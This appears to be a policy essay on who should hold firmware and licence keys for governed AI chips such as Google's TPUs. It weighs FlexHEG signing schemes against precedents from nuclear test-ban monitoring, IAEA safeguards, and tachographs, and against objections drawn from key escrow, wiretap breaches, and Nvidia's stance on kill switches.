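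*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The people who sign the firmware could therefore stop a chip from working but could not use the enclosure to destroy it. The enclosure makes cooling difficult, and Petrie and colleagues calculate that a chip losing 700 watts of heat through two centimetres of copper would run 42 degrees Celsius hotter than the outside of the enclosure.

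### Who approves a FlexHEG update

In the 2024 version, a chip accepts new firmware when a set number out of a larger group has signed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a stricter basic scheme for a treaty:

- The approvers are a few major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly.
- All of them must sign every change, so any one can veto it.
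- Each version works only for a limited time, for example three months, after which the operator must install a newer one.
- A majority can extend the life of the current version if the approvers cannot agree on its successor.

Giving each approver a veto protects against a government that wants to use the chips for its own political ends. But it also lets the approver least worried about a risk block a rule against it. Adding approvers slows the process and makes it more likely that one of them will be indifferent to a given risk, so smaller states might share one vote.

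The extension rule prevents one approver from shutting down every chip, but one approver can still block a security fix. Suppose a version expires on 31 March and researchers find a flaw in it on 10 February. If one approver refuses to sign the repair, the majority can extend the old version, and the chips keep running with the flaw. With five approvers and a 10% chance that each signature is missing, as in the worked example, there is a 41% chance that at least one signature is missing when the fix is ready, but only a 0.9% chance that there are too few signatures for an extension.

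*Technical Options* would let the number of signatures depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might require a smaller one. A chip can check whether a number is within a range but not whether a new program is an honest security fix, so an emergency procedure with fewer signatures would also be the easiest way to install a dishonest update. A short expiry date on emergency versions would limit the harm.

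There must also be a way to make operators install firmware that enforces rules. The proposed solution is a periodic licence that states the lowest firmware version a chip may run. The two keys then depend on each other, because a rule that the firmware signers approve has no effect until the holder of the licence key requires it. With three-month licences, an operator could put off a new rule for up to three months.

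To stop the signers from imposing ever harsher rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip could always return to a permanently approved firmware version, which might only limit cluster size. *Technical Options* points out that if someone finds a flaw in that version, nobody can repair it without the users' cooperation. An operator that wanted to cheat would then have good reason to go back to it.

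### Embedded off-switches and offline licensing

According to Ansari, the small security blocks in Petrie's metering design also serve as embedded off-switches that enforce a licence. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. The block generates a random number from tiny irregularities in a ring of circuits, and a new licence must carry a valid signature that matches this number, so an old licence cannot be reused. A circuit of about 9,000 logic gates checks the signature. If the block's allowance runs out, it halts the logic and the chip starts to produce errors.

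The blocks check signatures against public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents the foundry prints into the chip, so nobody can later replace the regulator's public key with Google's. An inspector with a microscope could also read the printed key and compare it with the regulator's. But if a thief obtains the private key, the old public key is still in every chip, so the designer would have to include spare keys and a way of cancelling the first one before manufacture.

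If every block needed its own signed reply, 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 200 million signatures at every renewal. Computers can produce that many, but human key holders could approve them only in bulk. The key holders would only set the rules for a signing machine, which somebody would have to look after.

*Technical Options* notes that if a chip measures an offline licence in clock cycles, an operator could report idle chips as busy and save the unused allowance for a large secret run later.

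The number of signatures required affects licences differently from firmware. *International Security Applications* proposes that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect well against a state that wants to disable a rival's machines, but it would do little to restrain Google, because the United States could license Google's chips even if the others refused. Requiring three signatures out of five would restrain Google, but it would also let three governments close down an American company's data centres by withholding their signatures.

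The same work describes a less threatening use for the licence key. A government might claim that some of its chips have gone missing, and the other parties could not tell whether it had lost or hidden them. If everyone could verify that the missing chips no longer received licences, the loss would matter much less.

### The licence key as the seat of authority

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) argue that whoever holds the licence signing key is the governance authority, so custody is a basic assumption about trust, not a technical detail. They suggest that a threshold of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent could hold the key.

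The argument comes from a mathematical model of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own over many steps. In the model, the people affected by an agent decide whether it may continue to run. Supporters and objectors each contribute a voting currency. The strength of a side is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution with the same total. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 units has a strength of 36, although the supporters gave only 20 in total. If the supporters' lead is large enough, the agent receives a licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip enforces it.

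The chip checks only the signature on the licence, so a key holder could sign a licence that the voters had rejected or withhold one that they had approved. Chandra and colleagues limit the first danger with a safety ceiling that no licence can exceed. A separate process sets the ceiling and a FlexHEG device enforces it. For this to work, the holder of the licence key must not also control the firmware that contains the ceiling. They also recommend that stopping an agent should start a review instead of acting as an instant kill switch. Their model is supported by proofs but has not been trialled, and it excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which they consider a vote inappropriate.

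Nobody has yet built shared control of this kind for AI chips. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative and lists open questions, including who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. The worked example gives a number for the second question only by assuming that a missing signature counts as a refusal.

Some agreements might not need a licence key. *International Security Applications* argues that devices which only verify claims give governments little new power, since the operator always knows what it is proving and can refuse. It also expects a verification agreement between two rival blocs to be more stable than one the chips enforce. If one side detects that the other has broken the agreement, it can abandon it at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a side that has secretly prepared a way round them can use it immediately, while its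 rival still has to unlock its own chips.

A company that designs its own chip could secretly build in a way around an enforced rule, so the company that the rule is meant to restrain has the best opportunity to escape it. A regulator would therefore gain more from outside control of the firmware that does the counting than from a switch that the designer may have left unconnected. If Google refused to provide a report or install an approved version, the regulator would at least know and could respond with fines or restrictions.

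## How have treaties and regulators handled instruments owned by the inspected party?

Arms inspectors and transport regulators have long relied on instruments kept on the premises of the party they are checking. They had to decide who would hold the keys and who could repair the devices, and some of their decisions would suit a fleet of TPUs better than others.

### Seismic sensors for a nuclear test ban

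A country can check a nuclear test ban by placing seismometers on its rival's territory to detect underground explosions. The country where the sensor stands is the host, and the country that relies on the readings is the monitor. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptographic research at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on how both governments could trust such a sensor when each expected the other to lie.

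*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how engineers would fit the seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone digging towards the seismometers would shake them and leave a trace in the readings. Random inspections would add a further check.

The keys had to meet three requirements. The host had to be able to read every message, because it would suspect a foreign device of sending out spying data along with the seismic readings, as Omura explains in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990). The monitor had to know that the host had not forged or altered the readings. If the monitor accused the host of a secret test, other countries had to be able to tell whether the monitor had invented the evidence.

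| Key scheme | Can the host read everything? | Can the monitor trust the message? | Could an outsider settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor encrypts its readings with a secret key that the monitor shares | No | Yes | No, because the monitor could have written the message |
| The sensor sends readable data with a short code computed from the shared key | Yes, except the code | Yes | No, for the same reason |
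| The sensor signs readable data with a private key that the monitor installed | Yes | Yes | No, because the monitor may have kept a copy |
| The sensor signs with a private key that it generated after both sides had sealed it | Yes | Yes, if nobody has opened the package | Yes, on the same condition |
| Each side contributes its own authentication channel, and every message passes through both | Yes | Yes, because it trusts its own part | Yes, unless the two sides colluded |

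The designers chose RSA, a public-key signature method, because there was no third party that both sides trusted and because the sensors would send about 10^8 bits (roughly 12 megabytes) a day. But a government could still disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. The package therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held a key that a defector could take.

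*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a scheme that chains two or more authentication channels together. Each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the participants collude, and no participant can discredit the data by acting alone, for instance by publishing its own key.

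On a TPU, the equivalent would be a report signed with both Google's key and a key in the regulator's module. Google could not claim that a thief had forged an unfavorable report with its stolen key, and the regulator could not fabricate one. A second signature adds little overhead, so the scheme would scale to hundreds of thousands of chips. It would also keep working after a firmware update, as long as the regulator's module stayed the same.

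Simmons assumes that a suitable sensor already exists and that the only way to cheat is to tamper with its data. This was reasonable for a seismometer, because one side could build several copies and let the other dismantle a sample. On an in-house chip, the inspected party designs the counter, so both keys could sign a false count.

A related plan showed that signatures can also leak information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States considered a way for the Soviet Union to verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Some signature methods let the signer choose a random number, and the signer can use that choice to send a few hidden bits, enough to reveal a missile's position. The two countries never used the plan. Google might have the same worry about a signing module from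 a foreign regulator. The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a signature method with no random choice.

### The test-ban network that countries built

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network has about 300 stations. Institutions in the host countries run most of them, so a station is more like a company's own data centre than like Simmons's buried tube.

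Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the system manages its signing keys. A security token at the station generates the key pair, so nobody has to transport the private key. The public key goes to a certificate authority through a portal run by the treaty organisation's secretariat. The international data centre in Vienna and the member states' data centres can check the signatures, and the international centre doesn't use data whose signatures fail the check to detect explosions. The secretariat authorises the main commands to a station, such as a calibration or a change of key, and the station's equipment checks the signature on each one.

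*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, an earlier Sandia report, recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members, because with a shared secret key, every state able to check a message could also forge one. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* described the central data centre as a potential single point of failure. National data centres reduce that risk because they can check signatures themselves. A regulator collecting reports from TPUs could likewise give copies to several parties, though Google would probably object to sharing its usage figures widely.

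Revocation lists in the network record the dates between which each certificate was valid. A chip fleet would need the same information, because an auditor reading an old report would have to know whether its key was valid on the day of signing. If 5% of 200,000 chips failed each year, 10,000 keys a year would go out of use.

The network also has a check that does not depend on keys. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with those of other stations. A large explosion registers at stations in many countries, so if a host faked quiet readings at one station, they would conflict with the rest. Chips in the same training run also do closely related work, so one that reported a much lower count than the others would stand out. But Google owns all the chips and could lower every count by the same proportion.

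The network's best-known data gap came in August 2019, when four Russian stations that detect radioactive material stopped transmitting in the days after a fatal explosion at a missile test range. The gap involved no forgery, and Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. Outsiders noticed quickly because they knew which stations existed and expected data from each. With an equally reliable register of chips, a regulator would notice just as quickly if a TPU stopped reporting, but it would still need a law that made failure to report an offence.

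### The IAEA's seals, cameras and shared instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and much of its equipment stays in plants that the inspected state or its companies run. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (IAEA, 2011) covers the main methods, including material accounting, seals, surveillance and data security.

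A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container or cabinet since the last visit. The traditional metal seal has two caps that close over a wire. The agency records the random marks inside each cap before use, and after an inspector removes the seal, staff in Vienna compare the marks with the record. This method works on the same principle as GPU fingerprinting and has no key that could be stolen. Electronic seals and modern cameras sign or encrypt what they record with keys that the agency controls.

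The closest parallel to an in-house chip is joint-use equipment, which the operator needs to run the plant and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs to inspect it. Under IAEA guidance, the agency must approve and install every upgrade and software patch itself. The operator may have to wait for the data and may never see some of it. If the agency has not adequately protected the equipment, its only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with it is "I don't know".

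This arrangement makes it harder for operators to repair and maintain instruments that their plants depend on. Tolk and Merkle, who studied the problem for Sandia, explain that the agency's staff need direct physical and electronic access to the instrument, while the operator's access has to be severely limited. Many installations also need special conduit and enclosures that reveal tampering, because a cheat can alter the signal in a cable before it reaches the device that signs it.

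These rules assume a modest number of instruments that change slowly. If a regulator's own staff installed each firmware update on 200,000 TPUs, at five minutes a chip, one update would take about 16,700 hours, or nearly ten people working for a year. Monthly updates would occupy around 118 people full time. Seals would be manageable at first, since the fleet would need only 3,125 if each rack held 64 chips and had one seal. But at 10,000 failures a year, there would be about 27 repairs a day, each of which would break a seal. The agency's power to approve updates could carry over to chips through the firmware signing key, and its requirement for tamper evidence could also carry over, but its practice of installing updates in person could not.

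Some instruments are designed to make tampering visible from a distance. In one design for monitoring stored items, the device destroys its own keys when it detects an intrusion and starts signing with a default key, so inspectors who see that key know that somebody may have opened the device. This would suit a large fleet, because software could scan 200,000 reports for the default key and inspectors would visit only where it appeared. Like other tamper protection, though, it would not restrain the chip's own designer.

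Another method leaves the operator in charge of its own instrument. A small box branches the signal as close to the sensor as possible and sends the inspectors a signed copy of every byte, without interrupting the plant's work. Engineers have tested this at the Springfields nuclear fuel site in England. In a data centre, a regulator could put such a branch on an electricity meter or a network cable. It would be much less useful on a TPU's operation counter, because the raw signal exists only inside the chip, so the branch would have to be part of Google's circuits.

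None of these devices can make a state cooperate. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled the inspectors. In June 2022 Iran began removing 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency knew at once both times, and governments then had to decide how to respond. But the agency could not recover what happened while monitoring was interrupted. A regulator that lost contact with a training cluster for six weeks would have the same gap in its records, although the cluster's electricity bills might partly fill it.

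### Jointly built devices and random selection

Checking a nuclear warhead is harder because the radiation that identifies it also reveals secrets about its design. An information barrier measures the radiation but shows only whether the object passes a test, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The host needs certification, meaning assurance that the device reveals nothing else. The monitor needs authentication, meaning confidence that the device works as described and that nobody has altered it. Each side therefore wants to be the last to handle the device before the measurement.

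Researchers at the American weapons laboratories proposed a procedure that lets both sides gain confidence at once:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
2. The host builds or receives several identical copies and certifies all of them.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the measurement, and one or more to take home.
4. The monitor's laboratory takes the second group apart, out of the host's sight.
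5. Both sides put seals on the remaining copies and keep them as spares.
6. The two sides test the chosen device on known objects and then use it on the warhead.

The host has examined every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the monitor takes. But it can't predict the choice, so cheating is a gamble. Suppose there are ten copies, and the monitor uses one and takes three home. If the host has rigged two, the chance that the monitor uses a rigged copy and takes home only unaltered ones is 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13%. No other number of rigged copies gives the host better odds. If there were only one copy, and only the host had handled it, cheating would work every time. The calculation assumes that the laboratory would recognise a rigged device, which is more likely if the monitor helped to design the device.

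These devices have little need for cryptographic keys because inspectors can stand beside them and read the result. Seals replace the keys, and each side holds its own. The designers also wanted simple, separate modules and source code that both sides could read. Another technique is the "blind buy", which means buying ordinary components on the open market without the seller knowing what they are for.

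Los Alamos calls random selection "complex and expensive" and advises using it only when necessary, in slides on a plutonium-measuring device that it developed with a Russian and another American weapons laboratory. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers together from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which ended without any warheads or warhead material under inspection. Nobody has used random selection to enforce a warhead treaty, so its record consists of laboratory work and exercises.

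Random selection would be more economical for AI chips, because factories make thousands of identical units and a few spares cost little. Secrecy is the larger obstacle, because engineers can design an information barrier that contains no secrets, but a TPU contains many. Random selection would therefore suit a small add-on better, such as the guarantee processor in a network card, which both sides could design openly. The regulator could choose units at random from each delivery to examine and have the rest installed. The two sides would have to repeat the joint design work for each new generation of hardware, so they would want to keep the add-on simple and rarely change it.

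The yes-or-no display would also suit some agreements. A joint device could add up the fleet's reports and show only whether the total had passed 10^26 operations. Google would reveal less about its business and might accept closer checks on the meters in return.

### The digital tachograph

A tachograph records a lorry or coach's driving time, speed and distance so that the police can check whether drivers have taken their legal rest. Unlike warhead detectors, tachographs are used on a large scale, in most of Europe's heavy vehicles. The haulage company owns the device, and the driver sits next to it every day and often has a reason to falsify its records.

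The EU's digital tachograph system has three levels of keys. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre holds the root private key and uses it to certify the public keys of national authorities. Those authorities certify the keys in tachographs and in the smart cards that drivers, companies, workshops and police officers use. The tachograph signs its records, and an officer at the roadside can trace the signatures back to the European key. *Appendix 11*, which covers these security mechanisms in the EU rules, builds on published standards for smart cards, signatures and motion sensors. The truck operator has the devices but cannot read or replace their keys.

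An international agreement on AI chips could use such a hierarchy, with a treaty body holding the root key and signing a few dozen certificates for national regulators, who would certify the chips on their own territory. No single office would have to handle hundreds of thousands of chips, and a state that lost its key would compromise only its own part of the system. But the EU rules let a tachograph's manufacturer generate the device's key. The risk is tolerable for lorries because tachograph makers do not run the haulage fleets, whereas Google both designs and operates its TPUs.

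Fraud was a problem before the digital system arrived. Older tachographs took their reading from a mechanical link, and later ones from electrical pulses. In 1998 the British trade magazine Commercial Motor reported a figure from Ross Anderson that convictions for tampering with this supply had risen tenfold after the change, though some of the rise may reflect better enforcement. Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* predicted that the planned smart-card system would be extremely vulnerable to mass forgery of cards and to manipulation of the whole system.

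Digital tachographs became compulsory in new lorries in 2006. In the best-known way of cheating them, a driver or company puts a magnet next to the motion sensor on the gearbox, and the tachograph records a moving lorry as parked. This needs no forged card, the keys stay secret, and every record has a valid signature. Some drivers also insert a colleague's card to keep driving past their own limit. A usage meter on an AI chip could be cheated in similar ways, by altering the signals it counts or by reporting one chip's work under another chip's name.

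The EU responded by requiring evidence that does not come from the sensor. A 2009 rule change required new tachographs to compare the motion sensor with an independent source of movement data, and models since 2019 also record satellite positions. European regulators took much the same approach after the Volkswagen affair, when they began to measure cars' emissions on the road. A tachograph manufacturer also needs official approval, including a security evaluation, before selling a new model, and approved workshops check each installed device at least every two years.

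That pace would be far too slow for AI chips, which may need a security fix every week. The tachograph rules partly avoid this problem by keeping the certified device simple, so that it rarely has to change when the rest of the lorry does. FlexHEG's separate guarantee processor would allow the same division, but regulators would have to watch the boundary between it and the accelerator, where tampering like the use of magnets on tachographs would take place.

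## Why do companies and governments resist outside control of the keys?

Companies and governments have good reasons not to give an outsider the firmware signing key and the licence key for a cloud company's AI chips. Whoever holds those keys could stop or reprogram machines that hospitals, banks and government offices share. Haulage companies accept tachographs whose keys they cannot read or replace, but those keys give their holder less power because they cannot be used to stop a lorry.

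### One key for a whole cloud

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a public post from August 2025, states the security objection bluntly. Nvidia says its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers, and argues that a switch able to disable them would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It says good security comes from several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut down the system. It also argues that a switch built into the circuits would be a permanent flaw that the owner could not remove, like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

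The objection is stronger for a cloud than for chips that customers run themselves. A thief who could load firmware onto every TPU of one generation would reach all the customers using those chips at once, including many who didn't know about the governance feature.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but left the police a way to listen:

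1. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key between two agencies, so that neither could use it alone.
2. During a call, the chip sent an extra field of data that contained the call's temporary key in encrypted form.
3. The receiving chip refused to work unless the field passed a check.
4. Police with legal authority could obtain both parts of the chip's key, recover the temporary key from the field and decrypt the call.

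The check used a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a caller could try random fields until one passed. The caller could then use the government's strong encryption while leaving the police with a field they could not use.

Nvidia presents Clipper's flaws as an opening for malicious outsiders, but Blaze's attack let users escape the government's access and did not expose anyone's calls. The attack is better evidence that whoever has the chip can defeat a control than that outsiders will take the control over.

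*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes a stronger case against escrow, in response to later American and British demands for police access to encrypted messages. Its fifteen authors include Blaze, and many of them had studied key escrow in 1997. They argue that an escrow key has to be both extremely secret and constantly available, and that each requirement makes the other harder to meet. The place that stores the key becomes a concentrated target, a corrupt employee can misuse it, and the added complexity makes mistakes more likely. The resulting vulnerabilities can also outlast the policy. Weak encryption that American export rules required in the 1990s was still causing vulnerabilities on the web in 2015, because site operators kept supporting it to avoid losing visitors who used old software.

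### Wiretap systems that intruders used

Some laws require telephone networks to give the authorities access to calls, and that access has been abused. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-access function of a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006 for money. Abelson and colleagues report that when the National Security Agency tested switches built to meet wiretap requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted.

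The best-known recent case is less clear. American law has required telephone companies to build in wiretap access since 1994. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, writes that a suspected Chinese group called Salt Typhoon breached at least nine American telecoms and broadband providers. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) relayed reports that the hackers got into Verizon, AT&T and Lumen by exploiting the wiretap systems. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, was more careful, noting that the original newspaper story said only that the hackers "might have accessed" those systems. He read the story's opening line as implying an attack on an intermediary company.

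The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests, but did not say the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems. The episode therefore shows that material about wiretaps leaked, but is weaker evidence that the required access let the hackers into the networks.

Governments cannot be sure of protecting such systems either. According to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), intruders entered the network that the FBI uses to manage its wiretaps, partly by exploiting the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor. A chip regulator would probably have a smaller security budget than the FBI and might also keep quiet about its weaknesses. Gallagher found that CISA had withheld for four years a 2022 report it had commissioned on structural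 vulnerabilities in the telephone networks.

### How far the escrow argument applies to chips

Escrow keys decrypt messages, so someone who steals one can read every recorded message it protects, even after the key is cancelled. Governance keys are used for signing, so a stolen one is useful only until the chips stop accepting it. The harm could still be severe in the meantime, because false firmware could copy customers' data as well as stop the machines.

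The police also wanted quick access. Abelson and colleagues point out that this ruled out keeping keys offline or splitting them among several holders, as engineers normally do with very valuable credentials. A chip that renews its licence every three months doesn't need such quick access, so the keys can stay offline in several vaults. Police access was also meant to work unnoticed, which made it hard to test. Outsiders could test a published licensing scheme, and only a handful of chip designers would have to implement it.

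Cloud companies already use keys of this kind. Google can reprogram its TPUs with its own firmware signing key, which a thief could also steal. Abelson and colleagues mention that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies. Even without a theft, one supplier can cause a wide failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines.

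Requiring an outside holder's signature as well as Google's would make such a theft less useful, but it would also make updates easier to block.

Theft of the licence key matters less than the objection suggests. A thief who copied the key could sign permissions that let chips keep running when they should have stopped. To stop chips, an attacker would have to prevent the issuer from signing, for example with ransomware, a court order or an attack on its vaults. The damage from such an outage would depend on how long each licence lasts.

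Suppose that licences last 90 days and renewals are spread evenly over the calendar. If each chip renews only on its last day, a seven-day outage at the issuer stops 7/90 of the fleet, or about 1,560 chips out of 20,000. If chips renew 30 days early, an outage shorter than 30 days stops none of them. But the same margin would let a company that breaks the rules keep running its chips for another 30 to 90 days after the regulator refused to renew. To halt a dangerous training run within hours, a regulator would need licences that expire within hours, and the security objection would then apply almost in full.

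### Urgent patches

Outside approval also slows repairs. If a TPU fleet needed 55 fixes a year, the 2024 count for Intel's and AMD's security technologies, and outside review took ten days per fix, about 1.5 known flaws would be waiting for repair on an average day (55 × 10 ÷ 365). Every reviewer who reads a fix also learns about the flaw it closes, so adding reviewers increases the chance of a leak before the chips are repaired.

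An emergency procedure would remove the wait but make a dishonest update possible again. The CrowdStrike failure suggests that some delay is useful, since a trial on a few machines would have exposed the fault. But such a trial takes hours, and an outsider would need much longer to look for a hidden function.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reports that officials demanded an explanation and documents about "backdoor safety risks". According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said it acted because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and because American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking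 and remote shutdown.

The regulator did not name an expert or describe any test of the chip. Xinhua, the state news agency, was more cautious in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), writing that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and do not let anyone access or control them remotely, and it published its post against kill switches a few days later.

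Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act or any similar bill when this happened. Proposals for a governance feature alone raised suspicion about a chip that, according to its maker, did not have one. Such suspicion hurts business, and designers have reason to fear it in other countries.

Chinese customers may still have doubts after Nvidia's denial. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so a customer can refuse an update but must trust the company if it installs one. Nvidia's post also leaves room for some governance features, because the company accepts diagnostic and monitoring software "with the user's knowledge and consent". Customers know about the Fleet Intelligence program, but it is doubtful whether a condition of doing business with Nvidia counts as consent.

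### Keys that another state holds

A European ministry that runs its services on Google's TPUs or Amazon's chips could object to a governance key held in Washington. Ansari observes that remote disablement would concentrate power over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, and that other countries already complain of "AI protectionism". The IAEA, by contrast, cannot switch off a member state's reactor. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because the rival develops its own chips faster. Hostility to governance keys could also speed up the development of rival chips, leaving more of the world's computing on chips that no verifier can check.

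The best reply to foreign governments that object to a US-held key is that they already depend on the United States. Google and Amazon have to obey American law, and Washington can order them to cut off a customer without any special key. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. A US-held key would still leave these governments worse off, because an order to a company leaves room for legal challenges, negotiation and public protest, whereas a chip stops working when its licence expires.

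American agencies would be at least as wary of a foreign key. In 2017 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because the software gave Kaspersky access to their systems and the Russian state could compel the company to help it. A foreign body that could sign TPU firmware would have deeper access than that, and the Pentagon buys cloud services from both Google and Amazon. An international body might be less alarming than a single foreign state, but Abelson and colleagues doubted that such an arrangement would be simple. They asked whether any one escrow agent could satisfy both the United States and China, and whether one government's consent would be enough to use a key.

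An agreement on AI chips could partly address governments' security concerns by exempting military clusters. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the United States voluntarily lets the IAEA inspect civil sites but excludes activities with direct national security significance. But the exempt clusters would be the obvious place to hide a prohibited training run, so other countries would want to know at least how many chips they contain.

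### What sovereign clouds protect

Cloud companies have already accepted outside key holders for one purpose. In a sovereign cloud, which is a service designed to keep a country's data under local control, the customer or a local partner can hold the encryption keys:

1. The cloud encrypts a file with a new data key.
2. A key system outside the cloud encrypts that data key with a master key, and the cloud stores only the encrypted copy.
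3. When a program needs the file, the cloud asks the outside system to unlock the data key. The key holder can refuse.
4. If the holder agrees, the cloud decrypts the file and processes it.

Google's External Key Manager and Amazon's External Key Store let cloud customers keep their encryption keys outside the provider's systems. In Germany, the IT company T-Systems agreed in 2021 to manage keys for customers of Google's cloud. This arrangement helps protect customers against American court orders, which can reach data that an American company stores abroad. If the key holder refuses to cooperate, the cloud company can hand over only encrypted files.

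Holding the keys to its own data gives a customer no say over the chips. The data is readable inside the provider's hardware while a program works on it, unless the hardware has further protection. The designer still signs the firmware and arranges the identity keys, and the provider can still end the service. A government that held the keys to its own tax records could withhold those records from Google's TPUs, but it would not learn how much those TPUs had computed for anyone else. It would also risk an outage, because the cloud cannot decrypt the records when the outside key system is down.

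S3NS in France goes further. It is controlled by Thales, a French defence and technology company, and runs Google's cloud software in separate data centres. A local operator like this can decide when to install an update, which is closer to the power a regulator would want over firmware. But that power covers only its own copy of the service, and the designers of the chips in those data centres still sign the firmware.

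### Trade secrets and liability

Outside custody raises concerns about trade secrets and liability, though Nvidia's post mentions neither. An outside signer adds little unless they read the firmware they approve, and reading it shows them how the chip works. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could expose sensitive information and hinder innovation. They would limit verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would exclude most companies' work. They also argue that chip companies could sell more if governments could verify how customers use exported chips, because governments might then not need to ban sales to whole countries.

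Liability would be harder to settle through technical design. Amazon's standard terms for rented servers give customers a credit on their bills when availability falls below a set level, but not when the cause is beyond Amazon's reasonable control. A hospital whose service stopped because a regulator had failed to renew a licence might get nothing from Amazon, and suing a foreign or international key holder would be difficult. The law that created the key could specify who pays, cap the amount and protect a company that had requested the required signature on time. Governments would probably accept such terms more readily for a rare failure than for weekly patches.

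### Keys that only sign evidence

Much of the resistance concerns mechanisms that enforce, which Ansari separates from those that monitor or verify. Some keys that an outsider might hold cannot stop a chip.

| Outside key | What a thief could do with a copy | What happens if the holder refuses to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key, which certifies chips' identity keys | Certify false chips until the regulator cancels the key | New chips lack the outside certificate but still compute |
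| Key in a separate module that countersigns reports | Forge that module's signature | Reports carry only the designer's signature, and the chips still compute |
| Licence key | Let unlicensed chips run | Chips slow or stop when their licences expire |
| Firmware key that works only together with the designer's | Nothing without the designer's key | Nobody can install an update, including a security fix |
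| Firmware key that works alone | Sign harmful firmware for any chip within the thief's reach | Nobody can install an update, including a security fix |

For the keys in the first two rows, the kill-switch objection and the delay to patches both disappear, because Google could update its firmware whenever it wished, but several difficulties remain.

An evidence key can become a control key if other software depends on it. Private AI Compute's key store already decrypts only for servers with a valid token. If Google's scheduling program similarly admitted only TPUs with a current certificate from the regulator, the regulator could stop 20,000 chips by cancelling their certificates. To avoid this, only the reports should depend on the regulator's certificate, and nothing else in the data centre. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce and suggest requiring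 several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A regulator with a copy of a module's key could forge a damaging report, so each module should generate its own key, as in the final design for the seismic sensors.

The collected reports would attract spies. Chinese agents once broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching. A register of where each TPU is and how heavily it is used would interest a rival's intelligence service or a saboteur. Ansari relays a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries. Reporting fleet totals instead of per-chip figures would reduce the damage from a leak, but it would give the regulator less to check.

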